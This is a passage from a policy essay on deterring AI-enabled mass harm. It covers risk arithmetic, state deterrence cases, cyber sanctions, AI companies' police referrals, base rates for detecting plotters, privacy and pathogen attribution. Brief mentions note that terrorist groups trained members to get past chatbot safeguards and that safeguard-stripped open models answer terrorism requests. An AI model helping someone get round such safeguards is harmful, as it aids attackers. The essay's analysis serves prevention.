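The probability that the number needed falls in that gap is 0.30 / 3, or 10%. If the range covers six orders of magnitude, from 1 to a million, and the residual starts at a million, the probability is 0.30 / 6, or 5%.

These figures assume that the residual starts at the top of the range. If it were only 30 people and the range were still 1 to 1,000, the risk would start at about 49%, and halving the residual would lower it to about 39%. The risk would still fall by ten percentage points, but that would be a fifth of the starting risk instead of a tenth.

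The uniform prior expresses ignorance, and small changes in how we apply it change the answer. Bostrom suggests that a new weapon might be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15% of eight billion people would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers, respectively. Cutting the number of undeterrable attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent the catastrophe in any of the five cases if all their attacks succeeded. Cutting it from 20 to ten would prevent it in the case that requires 12, leaving two disastrous cases instead of three.

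Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the possibility that attackers fail, but including it needn't change the result much. Suppose one success is enough for a catastrophe, and the expected number of successes is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude from a thousandth to a thousand. The average chance of catastrophe is then about 54%. Halving the number of attackers lowers it to about 49%, a relative reduction of roughly 9%.

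Bostrom's estimate is reasonable for someone that uncertain, but it describes the risk after the invention of a weapon that an average person could use to kill at least a million people. The failures of Aum and the Islamic State suggest that neither had such a weapon available. While attacks remain as difficult as they were for those groups, the expected number of successful attacks is probably well below one, so halving the number of attackers would cut the risk by nearly half. The threat of punishment is therefore most useful before such a weapon exists.

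### Copycats and shared failures

The 40% figure for ten attackers assumes that their outcomes are independent, but real attackers influence each other and may use the same tools. If all ten followed the same AI model's advice, and the quality of that advice alone decided whether they succeeded, they would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success would be only 5%. The chance would be highest, at 50%, if at most one of them could succeed.

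Shared tools could also make the outcome worse. If someone published a way around a widely used safeguard, every attacker's chance of success could rise at the same time. Ten attackers who had each seemed to have a 0.1% chance might then each have a 5% chance.

Attackers also copy each other. Peterson and Densley report that mass shootings may cluster in time, with a higher risk of imitation after a highly publicized attack, and the Violence Project found that 26% of shooters had shown an interest in past mass violence. Bostrom expects imitation after the first use of an easy weapon of mass destruction too, because everyone would then know that such an attack was possible. The number of attackers could therefore grow after the first successful attack, and a law that had deterred enough people before it might not deter enough of them afterward.

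## Can states be deterred from using AI to cause mass harm?

A government has a great deal to lose, unlike many of the attackers whom no threat would stop. It has territory that an enemy can bomb, an economy that other countries can cut off, and leaders who usually want to stay alive and in power. It also has more money and expertise than any terrorist group, so it could do more damage with the same AI.

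No court can imprison a state, so the threat of punishment has to come from other governments, through retaliation, sanctions or exposure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. That threat is meant to deter states from building powerful AI rather than from using AI in an attack.

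### What makes retaliation believable

A state faces punishment only if someone identifies it as the culprit and someone then acts. The punishment can be far worse than prison, since a leader who loses a war may lose control of the country and be killed.

Punishing a state is riskier than jailing a burglar. A government that retaliates puts its own soldiers and cities at risk, so an attacker may doubt that it will. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought the small American garrison in West Berlin deterred a Soviet attack mainly because its soldiers would die in one, which would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

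Schelling also pointed out that a threat needs an accompanying promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a failure of this kind in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection of essays on discouraging states from making biological weapons. She writes that Iraq's biological weapons infrastructure was effectively gone by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003, partly because of a defector's false story about mobile weapons laboratories. Leaders who remember Iraq may doubt that giving up a weapon will keep them safe. Stigler made the same point about punishing innocent people for ordinary crimes.

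### Syria before and after the 2013 threat

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". On August 21, 2013, government forces attacked the suburbs of Damascus with sarin, killing hundreds. The warning had failed to deter them. It was vague about the consequences, and the United States had not responded militarily to reports of smaller chemical attacks earlier that year, so President Bashar al-Assad had some reason to think the warning was a bluff.

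Obama then threatened air strikes. The British parliament voted against joining them, and Congress's approval was doubtful, but within weeks Syria accepted a Russian proposal to give up its chemical weapons. By mid-2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country. Schelling called this compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something, whereas deterrence uses a threat to keep them from doing something.

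The threat of strikes probably helped, since Syria had refused for years to join the treaty banning chemical weapons, then joined within a month of the threat. But Russia also wanted to protect its ally, and Assad gave up less than he seemed to. His forces were soon dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria could legally keep. In April 2017 they used sarin again and killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

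This time the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. International investigators have not attributed any later sarin attack to Assad's government, which is consistent with deterrence. But a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma a year later, and the United States, Britain and France responded with more strikes. Chlorine attacks had gone unpunished for years, so the government may have learned that it could use chlorine, but not sarin, without being punished. Confirmed chemical attacks became rare after 2018, but by then Assad had less need for them because he had won back most of the areas around Damascus.

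Russia protected Assad from punishment by the United Nations. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, another contributor to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, notes that Russia repeatedly vetoed attempts to condemn Syria, impose sanctions or refer the case to the International Criminal Court. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia.

### The Soviet programme that nobody stopped

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no firm evidence until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme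 in 1992.

Soviet leaders had little reason to fear punishment for developing these weapons, because they were unlikely to be caught and unlikely to be penalized if they were. The treaty had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even after the defection, the American and British governments raised the matter privately, because they did not want to damage relations with a leader who was ending the Cold War.

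Weak enforcement made it possible for the Soviet Union to cheat, but doesn't explain why it wanted to. Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when President Richard Nixon cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" consequences.

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war against the United States. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have deterred it, but the two countries never fought each other directly, and a disease might have spread back to Soviet cities. The case is therefore only weak evidence that nuclear threats deterred the Soviet Union from using these weapons. It does provide strong evidence that a treaty without inspections failed to deter the country from developing them.

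Deterring states from using a weapon requires different threats from deterring them from developing one. A major attack is hard to miss, even if no one knows who carried it out, while a secret weapons programme may look like vaccine research. Even if a state never intends to attack, other countries still have reason to worry about its programme, because it could have an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk or someone might steal a weapon.

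Punishing countries on suspicion would often mean punishing the wrong ones. The introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. The study concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

### Would naming the attacker be enough?

The collection's main strategy comes from Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane. They think the best way to stop terrorists is to keep materials and expertise away from them, but that this is difficult and perhaps impossible with states. For states, they propose changing what a government expects to gain or lose, through more transparency about biological research, better attribution, and consequences for violators.

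Gregory Lewis, who formerly led a biosecurity research team at Oxford, points out in the same collection that attribution deters only attackers who want to hide. A state that wants to display a weapon, or that uses one openly in desperation, loses nothing when others identify it. Lewis guesses that the chance to attack covertly supplies about half of the motive for pursuing biological weapons, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that, or a quarter of the total. He estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%.

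Lewis presents the estimate as speculative, and nobody has data that could confirm it. But his reasoning shows why even perfect attribution has limits. He expects better intelligence on secret programmes to achieve more than attribution, because it can also deter states that want to build a weapon in secret and then announce it.

How much proof a victim needs depends on its power. The United States can retaliate once it is convinced, without showing anyone its evidence. A weaker country has to persuade allies or the United Nations, while the accused state denies everything and accuses others. Muldowney adds that a victim may not want to admit it was attacked, because doing so could reveal weaknesses in its defences or lead to a war it can't sustain.

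Even a convincing accusation may have few consequences. After Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats, but the attackers have not stood trial. Two years later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the same type of nerve agent. Muldowney thinks sanctions have a mixed record, and cites research finding that they work better when the target knows exactly what it must do to get them lifted. She also sees some promise in universal jurisdiction, which lets a country prosecute foreigners for certain grave crimes committed abroad. It might deter a scientist or officer who hopes to travel abroad, though probably not a dictator.

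Transparency is supposed to reduce the fear that a rival is secretly arming. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the United States began its biological weapons programme in the Second World War partly because it feared that Germany had one, though Hitler had banned such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention now asks members to report on their research each year, but only slightly more than half have done so recently, and nobody regularly checks the reports. Clarisse Bertherat and her co-authors conclude that transparency can't do much alone, because someone also has to investigate suspicious findings and act on them. Even full inspections might not solve the problem, since the same laboratory can be used for medicine or for weapons.

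### Could engineered pathogens defeat deterrence?

In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the political scientist Yelena Biberman argues that genetically engineered weapons would be "nearly impossible to deter" because they could take countless forms, they might spread before anyone noticed, and the victim might never learn who released them. Biberman also thinks that AI and gene editing are removing the practical obstacles that made biological weapons unattractive, and that arms control with real verification is the only solution.

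The variety of possible weapons is a bigger problem for vaccines than for retaliation, because a country can punish an attacker in the same way whatever the pathogen was. But it needs to know who the attacker was, and the difficulty of finding out is a much stronger argument against deterrence. Governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, so a state might hope to pass off an attack as a natural outbreak or an accident.

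But the attacker can't be sure of getting away with it. Lewis notes that other countries may have hidden ways to identify the attacker, and scientists may invent new ones later. Anyone who knows the secret could also reveal it, as people who left the Soviet programme did. If an attack might bring nuclear retaliation, even a 5% chance of discovery could deter a cautious leader.

A pathogen that spreads easily also threatens the country that releases it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that this makes weapons capable of starting a pandemic militarily useless. The danger can deter an attack even if nobody could identify the attacker. The deterrent effect would weaken if a state believed, even mistakenly, that it could protect its own people.

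These arguments assume that leaders weigh consequences sensibly. Lewis warns that the governments most likely to want biological weapons, such as personal dictatorships, may also be the worst at this, and that secrecy keeps away people who might correct them. His example is apartheid South Africa, whose programme tried to develop weapons that would work only on particular races, an idea he calls technically implausible. Biberman is therefore right that deterrence is unreliable here, but goes too far in calling it "nearly impossible".

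### Charging and sanctioning state hackers

Cyberattacks provide the best-documented test of whether threats of punishment deter states, because governments carry them out constantly and other governments have often tried to punish them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counts 23 later sets of charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) found that 66 of the 120 people named in the indictments it studied were working for states.

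Hardly any state-backed hackers who are charged will go to prison. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, describes arrests as the exception, though it thinks charges may deter some individuals from working for certain governments. The main consequence for a hacker is being unable to visit countries that would extradite them. Axios' *The risks and rewards of charging state-backed hackers* (2021) says it is unclear whether such charges deter anyone, but they also inform the public and build support for other measures. Charges can also be slow, and CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* asks whether a state that expects them to take a year or more might act more aggressively in the meantime.

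China offers the best evidence that pressure can work. After the 2014 charges and a threat of sanctions, it agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen since mid-2014, but attributed this partly to reforms inside the Chinese military. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a *Washington Post* report that China had moved its commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency. If so, part of the apparent success was just other hackers taking over the work.

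Elsewhere the charges seem to have changed little. TechTarget quotes a 2019 report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found no sign that several indicted state groups, including Russia's Fancy Bear, were slowing down. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the charges, so they might still have prevented some.

The evidence on financial sanctions is similarly mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) compared payments through cryptocurrency addresses before and after the United States put them on its sanctions list. Addresses listed under sanctions on Russia moved almost $40 million in 553 transactions before being listed, and $162 in four transactions afterwards. Under another sanctions programme, addresses still made 305 transactions worth about $3 million after listing. Even the large fall may overstate the effect of sanctions,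 because anyone can open a new address.

### North Korea's thefts

North Korea has faced charges and sanctions for years, but its thefts have grown. Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that the country's hackers took a record amount in 2025, including $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. On October 28, 2026, the United States imposed another round of sanctions over schemes that use North Korean IT workers (The Korea Herald, *US sanctions North Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*, 2026). About a day later, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

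The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within days. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the loss at $6.3 billion and reports that about $3 billion was frozen early on. That left roughly $3.3 billion unfrozen, more than North Korea's hackers stole in all of 2025. *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) reports that American authorities have since recovered more of the money through court orders.

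The speed of the FBI's accusation shows that attribution alone doesn't deter. The United States responded by urging other countries to enforce their existing sanctions. Even South Korea hesitated. An official in Seoul said the circumstances were not yet fully established, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026).

More sanctions may deter North Korea so little because it already faces so many, just as a killer who already faces a life sentence risks little by killing again. Sanctions may even make theft more attractive, raising B as well as S in Becker's terms, because a country that can't trade normally has a greater need for stolen money.

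Freezing the money instead reduces the gain from the theft. But a researcher quoted by Greig says these hackers quickly pass stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who bear the risk of losing them. Freezes would still hurt North Korea if launderers paid less for stolen coins.

The penalty for stealing money is mild, so North Korea's thefts don't show that it would ignore a threat of war. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) observes that states mostly keep their cyberattacks below the level that would start an armed conflict, which suggests that they fear such a conflict. But cyberattacks that kill thousands of people may also be rare because they are hard to carry out, or because few governments have wanted to.

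### How AI and proxies could blur responsibility

States already use proxies to hide their role in attacks. Lohn describes governments that route attacks through foreign networks, and criminals who work for a state by day and for themselves at night. He expects that AI agents able to work alone could become a cheaper substitute for such proxies. A state could place the agents around the world, with few features that would link them to it.

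Investigators have often identified hackers by human habits, such as how they design an attack or reuse old code, according to Lohn's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). These habits may disappear if many attackers use the same AI models, or if a model can imitate another group's style. Lohn thinks AI could also help investigators sort through large amounts of evidence, and leaves open which effect will be larger.

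AI also makes attacks harder to attribute by increasing the number of suspects. Suppose the evidence after an attack fits one state ten times better than it fits any other suspect, and all suspects seemed equally likely beforehand. If only two others could have done it, the chance that the state is guilty is 10/12, or 83%. If AI has given twenty others the ability, the chance is 10/30, or 33%. A government might go to war if the chance were 83% but surely not if it were 33%, even though the evidence is just as good.

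A state that used AI to cause mass harm could blame a lone criminal, and a lone criminal could make an attack look like the work of a state. The victim might then retaliate against an innocent country, and a terrorist who wanted to start a war between the two would have succeeded.

### Helping terrorists

A state might also try to avoid blame by giving a weapon, or an AI model without safeguards, to a terrorist group. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that giving a group a nuclear weapon would be a poor way to escape punishment. Very deadly terrorist attacks are usually solved, few groups have state sponsors, and few of those sponsors have nuclear weapons, so investigators would have few suspects. The sponsor would also lose control of when and where the group used the weapon.

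That argument is weaker for AI. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, but a group could get a capable model from a government, a thief or a public website. If the group used an open-weight model, investigators would learn very little from its origin about who had helped.

Libya shows that other countries can punish a state that sponsors terrorism, though slowly. A bomb destroyed an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people, and the United Nations imposed sanctions when Libya refused to hand over two suspects. Libya handed them over in 1999, and in 2003 it accepted responsibility and abandoned its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Sanctions had hurt its economy, but the invasion of Iraq that year may also have influenced the decision. In 2011, NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which gave other governments another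 reason to doubt that disarming would keep them safe.

Many governments that would never arm terrorists might still tolerate dangerous people within their borders. The Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden, refused to give him up after September 11, 2001, and lost power within months. Threatening a government over what its residents do can work better when it firmly controls those residents. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that nations often pressure their own hackers to avoid trouble with other countries. A threat against a state can therefore restrain people whom foreign police could never arrest.

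Such a threat is useless against a government too weak to police its own territory. It could also backfire if failing to stop an attack were punished as heavily as ordering one. A government that discovered a plot too late would then have a strong reason to hide the evidence, when other countries would most need its help to find the attackers and contain the disease.

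## Does AI make attackers easier or harder to catch?

Governments can't sanction a lone attacker as they would a hostile state, so the threat of punishment depends on whether the police can catch the attacker. Most criminological evidence suggests that the risk of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Existing penalties, including life sentences, will therefore deter more people if AI makes attackers easier to catch, and fewer if it makes them harder to catch.

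### Where someone might notice

People who plan attacks can give themselves away at several points. An AI company may see their questions, a supplier may find an order odd, and a friend or relative may hear about the plan. After an attack, investigators can examine the weapon, the scene and the attacker's devices.

Suppliers and relatives sometimes notice what the police have missed. In 2011 a chemical company told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas. He was planning a bombing, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The FBI caught Theodore Kaczynski only after newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognized the ideas and phrasing.

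AI adds chatbot conversations to this list, but it can also do work that once required a helper, which leaves fewer people who might go to the police. The table gives invented probabilities that someone notices a plot at each point before the attack.

| How the attacker works | Conversations with AI | Purchases | Contacts | Noticed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With helpers and without AI | – | 20% | 30% | 44% |
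| Alone, with a company's chatbot | 20% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| Alone, with an open-weight model on a home computer | 0% | 20% | 10% | 28% |

The last column is one minus the chance that everyone misses the plot. For the company's chatbot, that is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 42%. The chatbot hardly changes the attacker's risk in this example, because the company's chance of noticing makes up for the missing helpers. The open-weight model cuts the risk by a third. The calculation treats the three chances as independent, though in practice a worrying conversation might lead the police to check someone's purchases.

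### Plots in which attackers used AI

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected plots in Europe and North America in which people used chatbots to prepare violence. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts "at least eleven" since the start of 2025. Its findings are based on twelve plots, which is consistent with that minimum.

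Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that existing counterterrorism monitoring missed attackers' use of AI in nearly every recent case. His company makes software for monitoring conversations with AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the best-known cases mostly support it.

| Case | What happened | When the authorities learned of the AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | A soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel | After the attack |
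| Florida State University, 2025 | A gunman opened fire on campus | After the attack |
| Palm Springs, California, 2025 | A man bombed a fertility clinic | After the attack |
| Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | A 16-year-old stabbed three classmates | After the attack |
| Sarthe, France, 2025 | Police arrested a 17-year-old before any attack | Unclear; the suspect and his lawyer confirmed it |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | A bomb exploded near the Red Fort | After the attack |
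| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | A shooter killed eight people | After the attack, though OpenAI had flagged the account |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack | Not disclosed |

The French case comes from the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025). None of these accounts mentions an AI company alerting the police in advance, but that may partly reflect which cases become public. If a company's tip stops a plot early, the police may not disclose it. And if an attacker uses a model at home and destroys the computer, nobody may learn that AI was involved.

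According to reports and lawsuits that Varga describes, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. Several employees allegedly recommended telling the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders judged the risk was not "imminent and credible" and closed the account instead. The shooter opened another account and attacked eight months later. OpenAI has since said it would refer such an account to the police under its current rules.

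Ordinary police work broke up most of the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the New Delhi explosion, without help from its chatbot records. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found the cell had used ChatGPT for research before the explosion. But Indian police had started investigating the cell because of threatening posters, and shortly before the blast they arrested several members and seized nearly three tonnes of explosive material. Officials suspected that the driver of the car carrying the bomb panicked and set it off early, so the arrests may have hastened the attack, just as the expectation of a police raid hastened Aum Shinrikyo's attack in 1995.

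### What AI companies tell the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides which users to report to the police. Automated systems scan conversations, and trained staff review any that are flagged. The company can then close the account, or investigate further if the danger looks serious. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also warn that people who break the rules may lose access or face "other penalties".

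OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how the total compared with earlier months. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Even good figures on referrals would not show how many dangerous users the company missed, and we would need that number to estimate the chance of capture.

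Anthropic has reported users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa counts two such reports within six weeks and complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either.

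Another Florida case has already gone through the courts. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the local sheriff received two months of his conversations. Detectives matched them to anonymous threats that the woman had received but not reported, and arrested the man in May. This account comes from *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026), which draws on court documents reported by the *Palm Beach Post*.

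He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges that together carried up to 25 years in prison. Under a plea deal the victim approved, he received eight years of probation, two of them with an ankle monitor, but no further time in jail and no formal felony conviction. OpenAI's report may have saved the victim's life. It also made punishment much more likely, because she had not gone to the police.

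This case was unusually clear because the man named a victim and a deadline. Someone preparing a biological attack might ask only technical questions for months. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

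Many of these users were probably curious or testing the model. But a rule about imminent danger is poorly suited to a project that could take a year. A serious attacker whose account is closed also learns that someone has noticed, but the closure doesn't put them at risk of arrest. They can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or move to a model that nobody monitors.

### Finding a few attackers among a billion users

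Companies could report more users, but attackers are so rare that most of those reported would be innocent. In 2025, police in the European Union arrested 486 people suspected of links to terrorism, according to Europol figures in Fortune (2026). The EU has about 450 million people, so at the same rate a billion users would include roughly 1,000 suspects.

Attacks are rarer still. EU countries reported 45 in 2025. About half failed or were foiled, and none caused mass casualties. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) reports that seven grievance-based incidents made up 9% of its total, which implies about 80 plots and attacks in the United States. A thousand plotters among a billion users is therefore a generous assumption.

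Suppose that in a year an automated system flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged plotters and clear 99% of the flagged innocent people. No one has shown that either step can be this accurate for this task.

| Stage | Plotters | Innocent users | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the chatbot | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
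| After the automated flag | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 891 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

The reviews would be affordable. At 15 minutes each, about a million would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 people working full time for a year. Police forces around the world would then receive almost 11,000 names a year, fewer than 900 of them belonging to plotters. At its recent rate, OpenAI would make about 800 reports a year for all kinds of violence, so it must be flagging far fewer people or applying a much stricter standard. A stricter standard leads to fewer reports of innocent people, but also to more missed plotters.

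For catastrophic misuse, a much smaller share of reports would identify real attackers. If only ten of the billion users were planning to kill thousands of people, the same process would report about nine of them to the police along with 10,000 innocent people, or about one real attacker in every 1,100 reports. The police could not investigate every report thoroughly, though they could check the names against suspicious purchases or earlier warnings.

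Reviewers would also find it unusually hard to clear the innocent people in this group, because a virologist, a novelist and a student writing an essay on terrorism may all ask questions that look dangerous. If reviewers could clear only half of the false alarms, the police would receive the names of 500,000 innocent people. Stigler's argument about punishing the innocent implies that frequent wrongful arrests would weaken deterrence.

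### The privacy objection

To find those few people, a company has to scan everyone's conversations. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it did this and might contact the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. Some may stop asking for help if they think an angry remark could lead to a police visit. That could make the public less safe, since some potential mass killers are suicidal people who might respond to help.

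Chatbot conversations can also mislead investigators. Defence lawyers quoted by NBC Palm Springs (2026) argue that a search bar is "neither a confession nor a crime scene". A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported messages in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. According to Rijo, the man denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

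One reply is that confidentiality already has limits when someone's life is in danger. In many American states, a therapist may warn the victim or the police when a patient seriously threatens someone, and some states require the therapist to act. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company reads a stranger's messages. OpenAI responds that its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. Varga also wants defined thresholds, documented criteria, and decisions that can be audited afterwards.

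These replies are convincing for explicit threats against a particular person, but much weaker for people who only ask technical questions, because it is hard to infer intent from the questions alone. Someone planning a biological attack may never make an explicit threat, so reports of explicit threats, which are the easiest to justify, are the least likely to expose that person.

### Attackers whom no company can report

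An attacker can avoid a company's scanning by running an open-weight model on their own computer, which leaves the developer with nothing to report. Removing a model's safeguards also makes it much more compliant. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models without safeguards answered almost every terrorism-related request in its tests.

Attackers who use open-weight models can still leave evidence. The most capable of these models need powerful hardware, and someone who rents it from a cloud company leaves payment records. Police who seize an attacker's computer may also find saved conversations with the model. But police usually find such evidence after they have a suspect, so it helps more to convict attackers than to identify them.

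Careful attackers are the most likely to take these precautions, and they are probably also the most dangerous. Monitoring hosted chatbots may therefore catch mostly careless people. If it catches 50% of careless attackers and 5% of careful ones, and there are equal numbers of each, it catches about 28% overall. But a careful attacker who understands this will expect only a 5% chance of being caught.

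Other attackers, such as Boko Haram, leave plenty of records but live where the police can't arrest them. Juelich interviewed former members of the group. Both of its main factions had set up AI units and used most of the popular chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The Islamic State had trained some of their commanders to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says the interviews took place mostly in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says 2025 and 2026.

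HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Boko Haram also used AI to avoid detection. An AI company that identified these users could close their accounts or pass information to Nigeria's army. But the threat of arrest adds little deterrence for people the army is already trying to kill.

### The hunt for the anthrax mailer

If nobody notices a plot in time, deterrence depends on whether investigators can find the attacker afterwards. Many shooters and bombers die or surrender at the scene, so their chat records mostly help to explain what they did. Florida prosecutors reviewed the Florida State University gunman's ChatGPT conversations after his attack, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. But someone who releases a pathogen may be far away before anyone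 falls ill.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard it can be to catch a biological attacker. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which relatively few laboratories kept. They later noticed that some of the spores grew into unusual-looking colonies, and found mutations that distinguished these colonies. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and tested them for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced them to a single flask at an Army laboratory in Maryland.

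The genetic tests identified only a flask, and more than 100 people could have had access to its contents. Investigators used other evidence, such as records of late-night laboratory work, to settle on Bruce Ivins, the scientist who looked after the flask. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove this by itself.

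The FBI had spent years pursuing a different scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government eventually cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

Ivins, if he was guilty, went almost seven years without facing charges. For someone who discounts punishment by 20% for each year of delay, a punishment seven years away counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. The case could still worry scientists who work with dangerous pathogens, since the FBI traced the attack to one laboratory among many. But the FBI could do this because few people had the strain. If AI enables people outside such laboratories to make a pathogen, investigators will have no comparable list of places to search.

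### Can DNA reveal who engineered a pathogen?

Investigators may learn more from the pathogen itself if someone has engineered it. Biologists have habits, such as reusing particular pieces of DNA, and a computer program can learn to link these habits to laboratories. Researchers train the program on thousands of DNA sequences whose makers they know, then test it on sequences it has not seen.

Accuracy has improved quickly. Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt (2018) identified the right laboratory 48% of the time, and Ethan Alley and colleagues (2020) raised this to about 70%. In a later public competition with more than 1,300 possible laboratories, which Oliver Crook and colleagues described in 2022, the best team named the right laboratory about 82% of the time and had it among its ten best guesses about 95% of the time. If each of those ten laboratories had 20 members, the police would have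 a manageable 200 people to investigate.

But these tests were easier than a real investigation. They used plasmids (small loops of DNA) that laboratories had openly shared, and the training data already included every laboratory the program had to identify. It would not include a first-time attacker working at home, so the program would list only innocent laboratories. An attacker who copied another laboratory's design might also direct suspicion at that laboratory. A pathogen taken from nature has no designer to identify, though investigators could still compare it with samples from other places, as they did with the anthrax.

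The method is therefore best for generating leads and ruling out suspects. It poses the greatest threat to professional scientists, who have work in the databases and careers to lose, and little threat to the novices AI might enable.

### Stopping a plot and deterring one

A company's report can stop an attack without deterring anyone. The man in Florida began describing his plan about seven months after OpenAI had said publicly that it might contact the police. He either didn't know, didn't believe it or didn't care, and the report worked because he kept describing the plan.

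Monitoring deters only people who know about it and can't easily avoid it. Suppose 100 people would otherwise plan attacks with a hosted chatbot. Sixty don't know that the company scans conversations, so the scanning might catch them but can't deter them. Thirty know and switch to an open-weight model or hide their purpose. The other ten know and have no good alternative, but some of them will attack anyway because they expect to die.

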